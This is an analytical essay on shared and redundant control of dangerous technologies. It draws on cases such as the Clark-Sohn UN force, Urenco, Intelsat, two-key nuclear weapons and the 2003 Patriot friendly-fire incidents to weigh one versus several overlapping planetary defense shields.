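
In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed rewriting the UN Charter so that only the United Nations would have an army. According to Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, countries would have disarmed in steps over ten years, and the new world authority would have had few powers beyond keeping the peace. Clark and Sohn revised the details in later editions, but these were the main safeguards:

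- Size: at least 200,000 full-time professionals, with a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. Countries would keep only lightly armed police.
- Quotas: every soldier would be an individual volunteer. No country could supply more than 3% of the force, of any branch or of the officers.
- Basing: the force would have no bases in the twelve most populous countries, which included the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Its main bases would be on islands or peninsulas that were easy to defend.
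- Command: five officers from smaller countries would run the force. They would answer to a council without vetoes, and the council would answer to the General Assembly.
- Weapons: a separate UN agency would keep some nuclear weapons in reserve. Only the General Assembly could release them, and only if a country had used a nuclear weapon or was about to.

If each country could supply at most 3% of the force, any majority would include soldiers from at least 17 countries, so a small group of governments could not take over the force by giving orders to their own nationals.

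The basing rule was less convincing. In 1963 Sohn suggested bases in Trinidad, Madeira, Iceland, Malta, Cyprus, Zanzibar and Ceylon. Zanzibar had a revolution the following year, and Cyprus had a coup and a Turkish invasion in 1974.

*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), from a study for the US disarmament agency, harshly criticized the whole design. Sohn wanted a committee in command to keep soldiers from becoming devoted to a single leader, but he offered no evidence that a committee could command an army or that small countries would have enough people with the necessary experience.

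Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, adapt the idea for a larger force without nuclear weapons. They would divide the world into 11 to 20 regions and keep 5% to 10% of the troops, weapons and arms factories in each, so that no country could gain a military advantage by seizing what was nearby. They raise the limit for each nationality to 5%.

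A force of 800,000 would cost an estimated $150 billion a year. One region could then hold up to 80,000 soldiers and their weapons. The other regions could eventually defeat a government that seized those weapons, but in a disarmed world its neighbors would have only police to stop it in the meantime. The nationality limit would help, because few of the soldiers trained to use the weapons would be the government's own citizens.

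### What the army would have to do

The economist Thomas Schelling looked at the problem from the international force's side in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963). He asked how the force would deal with industrial countries that had once had nuclear weapons. He did not expect anyone to find an ideal strategy for it, since finding one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union was hard enough.

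But the army would need a strategy. *Character and Mission* cites Schelling's argument that unless the force was purely ceremonial, it would have to be organized for particular missions. Governments would fight over which missions to choose, because the choice would shape world politics.

The hardest mission would be to stop a great power from rearming. If inspectors found that a large country was secretly building nuclear weapons, an army based on Malta or Iceland would have to bomb the factories or invade, whereas an army already stationed nearby could occupy the factories within hours. *Character and Mission* therefore preferred another of Schelling's ideas, stationing the force inside the large industrial countries.

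This would put the army where Clark and Sohn did not want it. The host could surround the bases, block the roads and cut off electricity and water. Other countries could withhold money or refuse to let the army cross their territory.

UN peacekeeping has faced several of these problems. During the Congo operation of 1960 to 1964, some governments withdrew or threatened to withdraw their troops to influence UN policy. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay their shares of the cost. In May 1967 Egypt told the UN force on its border with Israel to leave. The Secretary-General complied, and war broke out less than three weeks later. That force was small and had always depended on Egypt's consent, so a stronger one with a legal right to stay might have done better.

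Clark and Sohn's rules would solve some of these problems. Governments cannot call home soldiers who enlisted as individuals, and the plan included a reliable source of revenue. But soldiers who owe nothing to any government may become more loyal to their officers, and officers have often used that loyalty to seize power.

Schelling did not settle on a command structure. He mentioned that a distrustful authority might appoint several generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did when Hannibal invaded Italy. By the traditional account, the more cautious of Rome's two commanders did not want to fight at Cannae in 216 BC, but his colleague attacked on his own day in command, and Hannibal destroyed the Roman army.

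*Character and Mission* argues that the plan would work only if no state could challenge the force or cripple it by withholding facilities. A force that could make the United States, Russia or China disarm could also make that country do other things. Each would have to ask who might control the force in thirty years. If the force were too weak to worry them, it could police only small countries.

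### Urenco: three votes and one leak

Nobody has created such an army, but governments have shared other dangerous or valuable technology. Urenco uses gas centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. These fast-spinning machines can also produce uranium for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to set up Urenco in the Treaty of Almelo, reprinted in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971).

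The treaty entitled each country to an equal interest. Each also has one vote on a joint committee, which must decide unanimously. The committee approves the sites of major plants and any export of equipment, materials or know-how outside the three countries. These votes are separate from share ownership. When the Dutch government decided in 2013 to sell its third of the company, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that any sale would have to comply with the treaty.

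Britain, Germany and the Netherlands each have a plant in their territory, and none has tried to seize one. The unanimity rule has given them some power over one another's exports. In the late 1970s, Dutch objections delayed a contract to supply Brazil that Britain and West Germany both wanted.

The treaty would be less useful against a member that seized a uranium plant. The other members could ask for arbitration, but any party can block it on security grounds, and the member that seized the plant presumably would.

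The serious breach came from one employee, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked from 1972 to 1975 for FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that did research for the Dutch part of the project. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, van der Keur and colleagues, 2004) attributes the breach to poor security and help from former teachers and colleagues, some of whom did not realize what they were doing. Khan took what he had learned to Pakistan and led its enrichment program. In 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

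The three governments' votes had no effect on any of this because Khan did not ask the committee for an export license. The partners did not get prompt information through their votes either. The committee discussed the allegations in June 1979, according to Hansard (1979), the record of the British parliament. The following January, an MP asked why the Dutch had told Britain about the breach four years late. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that Britain had received an internal Dutch report in confidence and that she could not discuss its findings (Hansard, 1980).

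Dutch legislators learned even less. Officials had concluded by July 1979 that Khan had been able to copy parts of an advanced centrifuge called the 4M, according to the Dutch website Kernenergie in Nederland. The report parliament received did not mention the 4M, and the full version became public only in 2005. That year Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said that the CIA had asked the government to let Khan go so that the agency could watch him. If that is true, the United States, which was not an owner of Urenco, had more influence over the case than two of the company's three owners.

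When France joined the centrifuge-making business, the four governments wrote stricter rules. Under their 2005 treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), owning shares does not give anyone access to classified information. A country that loses secrets, or reasonably suspects that it has, must promptly tell the others and later report what its investigation found. These rules would have helped Britain in 1975 if the Dutch had followed them.

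Joint ownership protects a building better than it protects knowledge. Partners would notice if a country seized a plant, but they might not notice if it copied a drawing, because the original would still be there. The same is true of replicator designs and of the AI systems that some people want an international consortium to own.

### Eurodif: a share without any uranium

Iran's experience with Eurodif shows how little a minority share may be worth when the plant is in another country. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden founded the company in 1973 to enrich uranium at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden soon dropped out, and Iran took over Sweden's stake through a holding company it owned jointly with France. Iran owned 40% of the holding company, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect share was 10%. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion for the plant and gained the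 right to buy 10% of its output.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government stopped its payments and asked for its money back. When it later wanted enriched uranium, France refused to supply any. The two countries argued over the loan and the canceled contracts until 1991, when France agreed to a settlement that brought its total repayments to about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its share but still received no uranium.

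Iran's decision to cancel complicates the case, since a customer that stops paying cannot expect deliveries. Eurodif is also an imperfect test of whether votes can restrain a host. France had the plant and, counting the holding company, controlled more than half the shares, so it would have won whether possession or votes decided the matter. Even so, Iran had bought its legal rights to obtain fuel, and they led to a refund instead.

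Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as a reason not to depend on foreign enrichment. Iran built its own enrichment plant at Natanz, using centrifuges based on designs that Khan had taken from another joint venture, in the Netherlands.

### Intelsat: the majority that gave way

Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, is the best example of the power of votes in a jointly owned system. When it began in 1964, the American company Comsat held 61% of the shares and votes and also managed the system. Each member's share was based on its expected international traffic. Comsat's share could fall as new members joined, but not below 50.6%. Comsat could therefore block any decision, but on important questions it also needed the support of members with at least another 12.5% of the votes.

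Other countries disliked this arrangement and negotiated a new one, which took effect in 1973. Shares were now based on each member's use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. Comsat's share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s as other countries' traffic grew. An international staff took over management.

The United States gave up control even though American companies built almost all the satellites and American rockets launched them. One reason is that an international telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at each end. If other countries had refused to connect their stations, the Americans could not have used the satellites for calls to those countries.

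Hardware mattered more in another dispute, over Symphonie, an experimental communications satellite built by France and West Germany. The two countries had no suitable rocket of their own. Only the United States could offer a launch, so it could insist that they not use the satellite to compete commercially with Intelsat. They accepted, and their frustration helped persuade European governments to build the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979.

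A planetary defense system would be more like the rocket than the telephone network, because an interceptor works without the cooperation of the country it is aimed at.

### Nuclear weapons with two keys

Physical controls can give a partner a veto that works even if others ignore the law. Between 1958 and 1963, Britain's air force operated 60 American-built Thor missiles in eastern England. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the nuclear warhead. Britain owned the missiles and the United States kept custody of the warheads, so neither country could use them in a nuclear attack without the other.

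The second key let a host stop a launch from its own territory, but the United States could still take the warheads away or fire other missiles from somewhere else. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove similar American missiles from Turkey. Nobody consulted Turkey, although its forces shared control of the missiles.

Requiring two keys to use a weapon did not protect it from theft either. When American legislators and scientists toured NATO bases in 1960, they found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to take off. At one base the only American guard was a young soldier with a rifle. Two years later President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe.

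The early locks were simple, but later versions used longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. A thief with ten guesses at a six-digit code would have a one in 100,000 chance of getting it right, assuming whoever set the code chose it at random. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that for years the code for the country's own Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, though the Air Force denied it.

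The locks may have mattered in July 2016, when part of Turkey's military attempted a coup. The United States was storing about 50 nuclear bombs at Incirlik, a Turkish air base. The authorities cut off the base's outside electricity for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander for supporting the plot. Nobody is known to have tried to take the bombs, so the episode did not test the vaults or the locks. Without those protections, though, the plotters could have gained access to the bombs.

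When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Analysts commonly estimated that Ukraine would need 12 to 18 months to gain working control of the warheads, and other governments used that time to bargain. By 1996 Ukraine had sent them all to Russia in return for money, reactor fuel and promises to respect its borders. Russia had signed those promises, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, so a future host state may be less willing to trade weapons for assurances.

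### What restrains the host

| System | Who held the hardware | Who held the votes | Which prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco, after the Khan leak | The Netherlands | Three governments, equally | Custody: the Dutch controlled the evidence |
| Eurodif, after 1979 | France | France, with Iran in a small minority | Custody, which the majority of votes supported |
| Intelsat, on members' shares | Mostly the United States | Members, according to use | Votes, because the Americans needed partners |
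| Intelsat, on launching Symphonie | The United States | Members, according to use | Custody of the rockets |
| Two-key missiles in Turkey | American warheads, Turkish missiles | Both had to agree to a launch | Custody: the United States took the warheads away |

None of these hosts openly seized a plant or weapon from its partners. Most were allies with good reasons to stay friendly, so their restraint is weak evidence of what rivals would do. Egypt's takeover of the Suez Canal is a more hostile case, although Egypt was not a member of the company that ran the canal. The British government owned 44% of the company and French investors owned most of the rest. Egypt nationalized the company in July 1956. Britain and France invaded along with Israel, but American pressure forced them to withdraw. Egypt kept the canal and compensated the shareholders.

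Legal shares seem to restrain a host country mainly when it needs something from the other owners. Intelsat's members needed one another's ground stations, and Urenco's owners needed one another's markets and technology. Designers of a joint defense system could create this kind of dependence, for example by making the interceptors in one country and their guidance units in another. The dependence would weaken if the host learned to make the missing parts.

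Technical locks give the other owners time to respond to a seizure. A lock is strong enough if breaking it takes longer than the other owners need to notice the seizure, agree on a response and carry it out. If they need one week to notice, four to agree and nine to act, the lock must hold for more than 14 weeks. A lock that holds for a year leaves a wide margin, but one that engineers can bypass in a month is too weak, even if it works as designed.

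Requiring a key from every owner would stop a host from using the shield alone, but it would also let any one owner switch it off, as would requiring a unanimous vote to renew it. Such locks also suit only shields that act slowly. Deflecting an asteroid takes years, which gives five governments time to turn their keys, but an interceptor with 15 seconds to fire needs its keys turned in advance, so anyone who seized the control room could fire it without the other owners' help.

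## Do overlapping shields check one another or collide?

If the world's only shield needs five keys, any one keyholder can switch it off. With five separate shields, four would remain if somebody disabled or captured one. This redundancy can make a system far safer, provided the shields do not all fail together or damage one another.

### A bridge with a spare cable

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler explained redundancy with a suspension bridge that needs five cables and has six. Each cable has a 1-in-365 chance of breaking each day, and a crew can replace a broken one within a day, so the bridge falls only if two cables break on the same day. There are 15 pairs of cables, so the chance of that on a given day is about 15 × (1/365)², or one in 8,900, which gives the bridge an average life of about 24 years. Drexler wrote that it would last about ten years, an error noted in the web edition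 of his book.

Each added cable multiplies the bridge's life by more than a hundred, as long as the cables break independently. But suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each day that an earthquake or a batch of bad steel breaks every cable at once. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw defeats several supposedly independent safeguards.

| Cables | Average life if cables break independently | Average life with the common cause added |
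|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 days | 73 days |
| 6 | 24 years | 22 years |
| 7 | 3,800 years | 256 years |
| 8 | 700,000 years | 274 years |

The common cause occurs about once in 274 years, so adding cables cannot make the bridge last longer than that on average. It hardly matters with six cables, but with eight it accounts for almost all of the danger, so the builders would do better to inspect the steel than to add a ninth.

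Common causes of failure can be hard to foresee. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a DC-10 airliner on which one engine exploded and cut all three redundant hydraulic systems.

Drexler advised people who did not trust a design process to use redundant components that different teams had designed independently. In 1986, two computer scientists published a test of whether that works.

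### Twenty-seven programs for one interceptor

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes have several teams write the same program. The versions run side by side and the system takes the majority answer, so a mistake in one does no harm if the others are right. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether teams working separately make mistakes independently of one another.

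Knight and Leveson used a small missile shield as their test problem. The program read simulated radar echoes, applied 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from one specification and agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases, which they compared to about 20 years of real use.

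Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the cases right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. One condition asked whether three radar echoes lay in a straight line. A programmer can test this by calculating the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is 180 degrees when that point is between the other two and zero when it is at an end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The programs that failed together came from both universities, and one of the most experienced programmers made several of the same mistakes as the students.

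The experiment is limited because its programs were short and it counted an error in any of 241 results as a failure, even though most of those results were intermediate steps rather than the launch decision. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that the method is useless.

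Nobody can establish by testing that overlapping shields would fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for systems that must be extremely reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a shared flaw would cause a failure less than once in 10,000 years, the owners would need about 30,000 years of operation without such a failure.

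Writing several versions of the same program used to be too expensive for most projects. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), AI has made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with the method again. But AI models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one popular test, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Five rival alliances that buy software from five companies might therefore still end up with the same flaw.

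### What five shields do to the risk of capture

Suppose each shield has a 10% chance of being captured within a decade. If there is only one shield, the chance of domination is 10%. With five shields and unrelated captures, the chance that at least one is captured rises to 41%, but the chance that a majority are captured is only 0.9%. That figure overstates the chance of domination, because three separate captors might not cooperate.

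Whether five shields are better than one therefore depends on what happens after the first capture. If a single captured shield can subdue the world before the others respond, having five quadruples the risk of domination. If the others always stop it, having five cuts the risk by more than nine-tenths. Five shields are safer than one only if the others stop a lone captor more than about 79% of the time.

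Aircraft designers face a similar choice. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), as quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, the political scientist Scott Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are violent enough to destroy the plane's other engines too. If each engine has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing during a flight, a plane with one engine has the same chance of losing all power. A second engine reduces the risk to about 0.8 in 1,000, but a third raises it to 1.2 in 1,000. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

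The safest number of shields depends on what fraction of captures would lead immediately to domination. If the fraction were 40%, two shields would be slightly safer than one, but three would be more dangerous than one. Five would be safer than one only if the fraction were below about 20%.

### When more guards bring less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that adding guards could backfire in three ways.

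One risk of adding guards is common-cause failure, because each new guard might be working for the attackers. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites without nuclear material.

Another risk is shirking. Guards, unlike spare engines, may pay less attention because they know somebody else is watching, and the owners of overlapping shields could do the same. Suppose one careful owner would notice 90% of plagues. If four more owners join and everyone's effort slips until each notices only half, the group still misses just 3%. The five together would do worse than the careful owner alone only if each noticed less than about 37%.

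Sagan's third concern was overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the backup. He believed this helped destroy the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals (O-rings). The night before the launch was cold, and managers at the booster's manufacturer wanted to postpone. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them about the second seal, but the cold had weakened both. Governments with several shields might likewise tolerate more dangerous laboratories.

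In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn accepts that these effects exist but questions their strength. Sagan's example subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness each time another guard joins, so a guard who is 75% effective alone becomes useless in a group of six. If each newcomer reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, six guards together are about 91% effective. If the reduction is only 5%, adding guards soon brings the group close to 100%. No public data showed which version was right.

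Bunn also gives reasons why larger forces might work better. Guards are more likely to stay and fight if they expect to win. A larger force can also make people work in pairs, or in threes, as Russia does with its nuclear weapons. A single traitor could decide a battle between five guards and three attackers, but probably not if there were twenty guards.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three effects in a computer simulation. When the model included insiders, security fell as the guard force grew, and shirking made it fall further. Without insiders, shirking wasted money but did not make the site less safe. Overcompensation alone did not reverse the gains either, but it kept the site close to the point where insiders could do serious damage. Better supervision solved the problem, which is unsurprising because the model assumed that infiltration becomes easier when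 hiring outpaces supervision. Still, the results suggest that each new shield should come with more people to inspect it.

### What rival forces do to coups

The closest historical evidence on overlapping shields comes from rulers who counterbalance their armies with rival forces. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) describes how De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents and other sources to compile data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She included rulers who fell as well as those who survived, because studying only survivors could not show whether the rival forces had saved them.

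Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers with such forces. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) examines 16 cases to find out why. The main reason was that some soldiers had an incentive to resist. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may expect a new regime to disband them, so they fight for the old one. De Bruin also considered whether plotters find it harder to coordinate with officers from separate forces, but this mattered less.

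This supports the case for overlapping shields, since it suggests that expecting to lose from the capture is enough to make a rival force stop a captor, even if that force isn't especially virtuous. If someone captured one of five shields, the owners of the other four would usually have that motive, unless the captor offered them a share.

De Bruin says in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that counterbalancing makes coups harder to carry out but "doesn't actually deter coup attempts." The risk of an attempt was higher in the year after a new rival force was created. Officers may resent losing money and status to the new force, or try to act before it is ready.

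According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the increase came with new militias and intelligence services. New presidential guards and militarized police showed no significant effect. De Bruin also could not rule out the alternative explanation that rulers create rival forces when they already expect a coup.

Suppose a rival force cuts an attempt's chance of success from 50% to 30%. Attempts would have to become two-thirds more common to put the ruler in as much danger as before, so the force could make the ruler safer even if it provoked some attempts.

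But a failed coup can still do harm. De Bruin found that coup attempts were more likely to grow into civil wars when an armed rival force existed. In the Dominican Republic, a coup in 1963 was bloodless, but another in 1965 turned into a civil war. The resistance that can stop a coup can also turn it into a war. A civil war usually destroys part of one country, while a war between planetary defense systems could do as much damage as the catastrophe they were built to prevent.

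De Bruin's evidence comes mostly from countries with weak traditions against coups, and all the forces she studied had a government above them. The operators of overlapping shields would have no such authority above them, so a dispute between them might be harder to end.

### One finger on the trigger, or five

When five shields cover the same sky, their owners need a rule for deciding when to fire. Suppose each shield correctly identifies 95% of real threats, misclassifies one harmless object in 1,000 as a threat, and detects 10,000 harmless rockets, aircraft and satellites a year. If the shields' errors are independent, the results vary greatly with the rule.

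| Rule | Real threats missed | Wrongful strikes | Captured shields needed to fire at will | Captured shields needed to block all defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may fire | 1 in 3.2 million | 50 a year | 1 | 5 |
| Two must agree | 1 in 33,000 | 1 every 10 years | 2 | 4 |
| Three must agree | 1 in 860 | 1 every 10,000 years | 3 | 3 |
| All five must agree | Almost 1 in 4 | Practically never | 5 | 1 |

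As with declaring a threat, the middle rules are much better than either extreme. Requiring two votes would suit a danger that could kill everyone, while requiring three would suit one the world could survive.

An error shared by every sensor would undo most of this. If one harmless object in 10,000 registers as a threat on every sensor, as a space rocket built from an old missile might, there will be at least one wrongful strike a year even if all five must agree.

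The middle rules also have a political problem, because an alliance with its own interceptors can fire them whatever it has promised. Separate shields therefore follow the "any one may fire" rule unless their owners accept locks that others control, and then the shields are no longer fully separate. A government that trusts its rivals enough to accept such a lock also has less reason to want its own shield.

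### Patriots over Iraq

The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed that defenses can attack their own side. The United States and its allies had dozens of Patriot batteries in the region. Patriot is an American system of radars and ground-based interceptors that can shoot down missiles and aircraft.

On March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile attacking the battery's radar. British investigators found that the criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad and that the jet's electronic identification had probably failed. The battery also had no link to the wider network, through which others might have corrected the mistake.

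About a day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but did not injure the soldiers nearby. On April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defense analyst Paul Scharre recounts that the crew had seen what looked like an incoming missile but was probably a false image caused by interference between Patriot radars close together. Headquarters told the crew to ready the launchers, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

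Such mistakes were rare compared with the number of flights. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 flights by the United States and its allies, and the batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. But the batteries faced only nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. A planetary defense system would encounter even more harmless objects for each real threat, because most of the dangers it guards against might never appear.

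Newer equipment has not solved the problem. In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea, and the drone survived only because the missiles malfunctioned. In December the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter, whose crew ejected safely.

All these forces were allies that shared identification codes and had good reason to protect one another. Rival alliances might keep their codes and patrol routes secret, which would make accidental shootings more likely. They would also find it harder to believe that a shooting had been an accident.

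### How a collision could start and spread

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had overemphasized the dangers of redundancy. He divided related failures into those with a common external cause and those in which one failure induces another. The bad steel in Drexler's bridge is an example of the first kind, and collisions between shields are an example of the second. These collisions become more likely as the number of shields grows.

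The simplest way for two shields to collide is through mistaken identity. A shield contains things that another shield is built to stop, such as fast rockets, laboratories that handle germs, or machines that hunt other machines. The American F-16 pilot and the Patriot crew were both defending themselves, and each mistook the other for an attacker. American and Chinese interceptors might one day be in the same position in orbit.

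Fear of being struck first could also start a fight, especially while the shields are still under construction. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose an owner suffers no harm in peace, 10 units of harm if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first. The owner has reason to strike if it believes the chance that its rival is about to strike is more than 10%. The rival can do the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid. If both shields could survive a surprise attack well enough to reduce the harm from 100 to 20, the owner would need to believe the chance was more than 50%.

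Automated retaliation could make a small mistake much larger. Suppose one of five shields hits something harmless, and each of the other four has a 20% chance of treating the shot as an attack and firing back. If every later shot carries the same risk, each shot provokes 0.8 more on average, for an average total of five shots including the first. If the chance of firing back rises to 25%, each shot provokes one more on average, and the average total is limited only by the supply of weapons. With only two shields, the same 25% chance would lead to an average of 1.3 shots.

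There is little evidence about how real automated defenses would interact. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which people commanded forces that included autonomous weapons. The speed of these weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended, but a single game cannot show how often that would happen.

Financial markets offer a better-documented case. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. As prices fell, automated traders began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded about 27,000 of one important contract but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in that contract for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. Each program was following its own rules, and the interaction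 between them caused the damage. The exchange could stop all the traders at once, but overlapping shields would have no similar safeguard unless their owners created one.

More shields also mean more pairs that could collide. Two shields form one pair, and five form ten. The shield in the first section's example was worth having only if it added less than 0.9 in 1,000 of new risk a year. If a collision would be as bad as the original catastrophe, each of the ten pairs would have to collide less than about once in 11,000 years to stay under that limit, assuming nobody ever captured a shield.

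### Designs that favor checking

Some measures that protect against common-cause failures make collisions more likely. If every alliance writes its own software and keeps the code secret, an attacker cannot defeat all the shields with one flaw, but the shields will be worse at recognizing one another. Sharing everything would have the opposite effect.

The owners can avoid much of this conflict by sharing facts about their movements while keeping their designs separate. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on signals for their warships to use near one another and agreed to ban simulated attacks. In 1988, they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Neither agreement required them to share control or secrets. Shield owners could announce launches and patrols in the same way, but each would still need its own sensors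 because a captor could make false announcements.

Separate rules for firing at outside threats and at other shields would also help. Two owners might be enough to authorize action against a missile or a plague, but an attack on a shield should need at least three, and people should make the decision. The other owners could first try reversible steps, such as jamming the captured shield's signals or blocking its launches. Trying these first would give a captor more time, so it works only if no single shield can win quickly.

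Shields that can survive a first attack make such patience safer. Owners could spread their equipment out, hide some of it and keep spare parts in different countries. They could also limit each shield to enough weapons to stop an outside attacker but not to destroy four rivals. If they built the shields in matching stages, no owner could win by finishing first. Inspectors would have to confirm each stage, which was already a difficult problem for the Baruch Plan, when only one country had the bomb.

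Engineers often design systems to stop when their parts disagree. Knight and Leveson mention Swedish railway signals that turn red if two programs give different answers. Stopping is safe for a train, and fairly safe when the alleged threat is an asteroid ten years away or a sealed laboratory that inspectors can visit. It is not safe when a missile is already in flight, so owners who want automatic pauses would have to exempt the fastest dangers. A captor would probably then describe its attack as a response to one of those dangers.

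Owners could test many of these choices before relying on them. Bunn recommends mock attacks on nuclear sites, designed by teams independent of the guards, to learn how the size of a force affects its performance. Shield owners could hold similar exercises in which one shield's operators secretly play the captor and the other operators have to notice, agree and respond. If they succeeded less than about 79% of the time, five shields with the capture risks described earlier would be more dangerous than one. Success in an exercise would be weaker evidence than failure, because everyone would know that it was a test and that nobody would shoot back.
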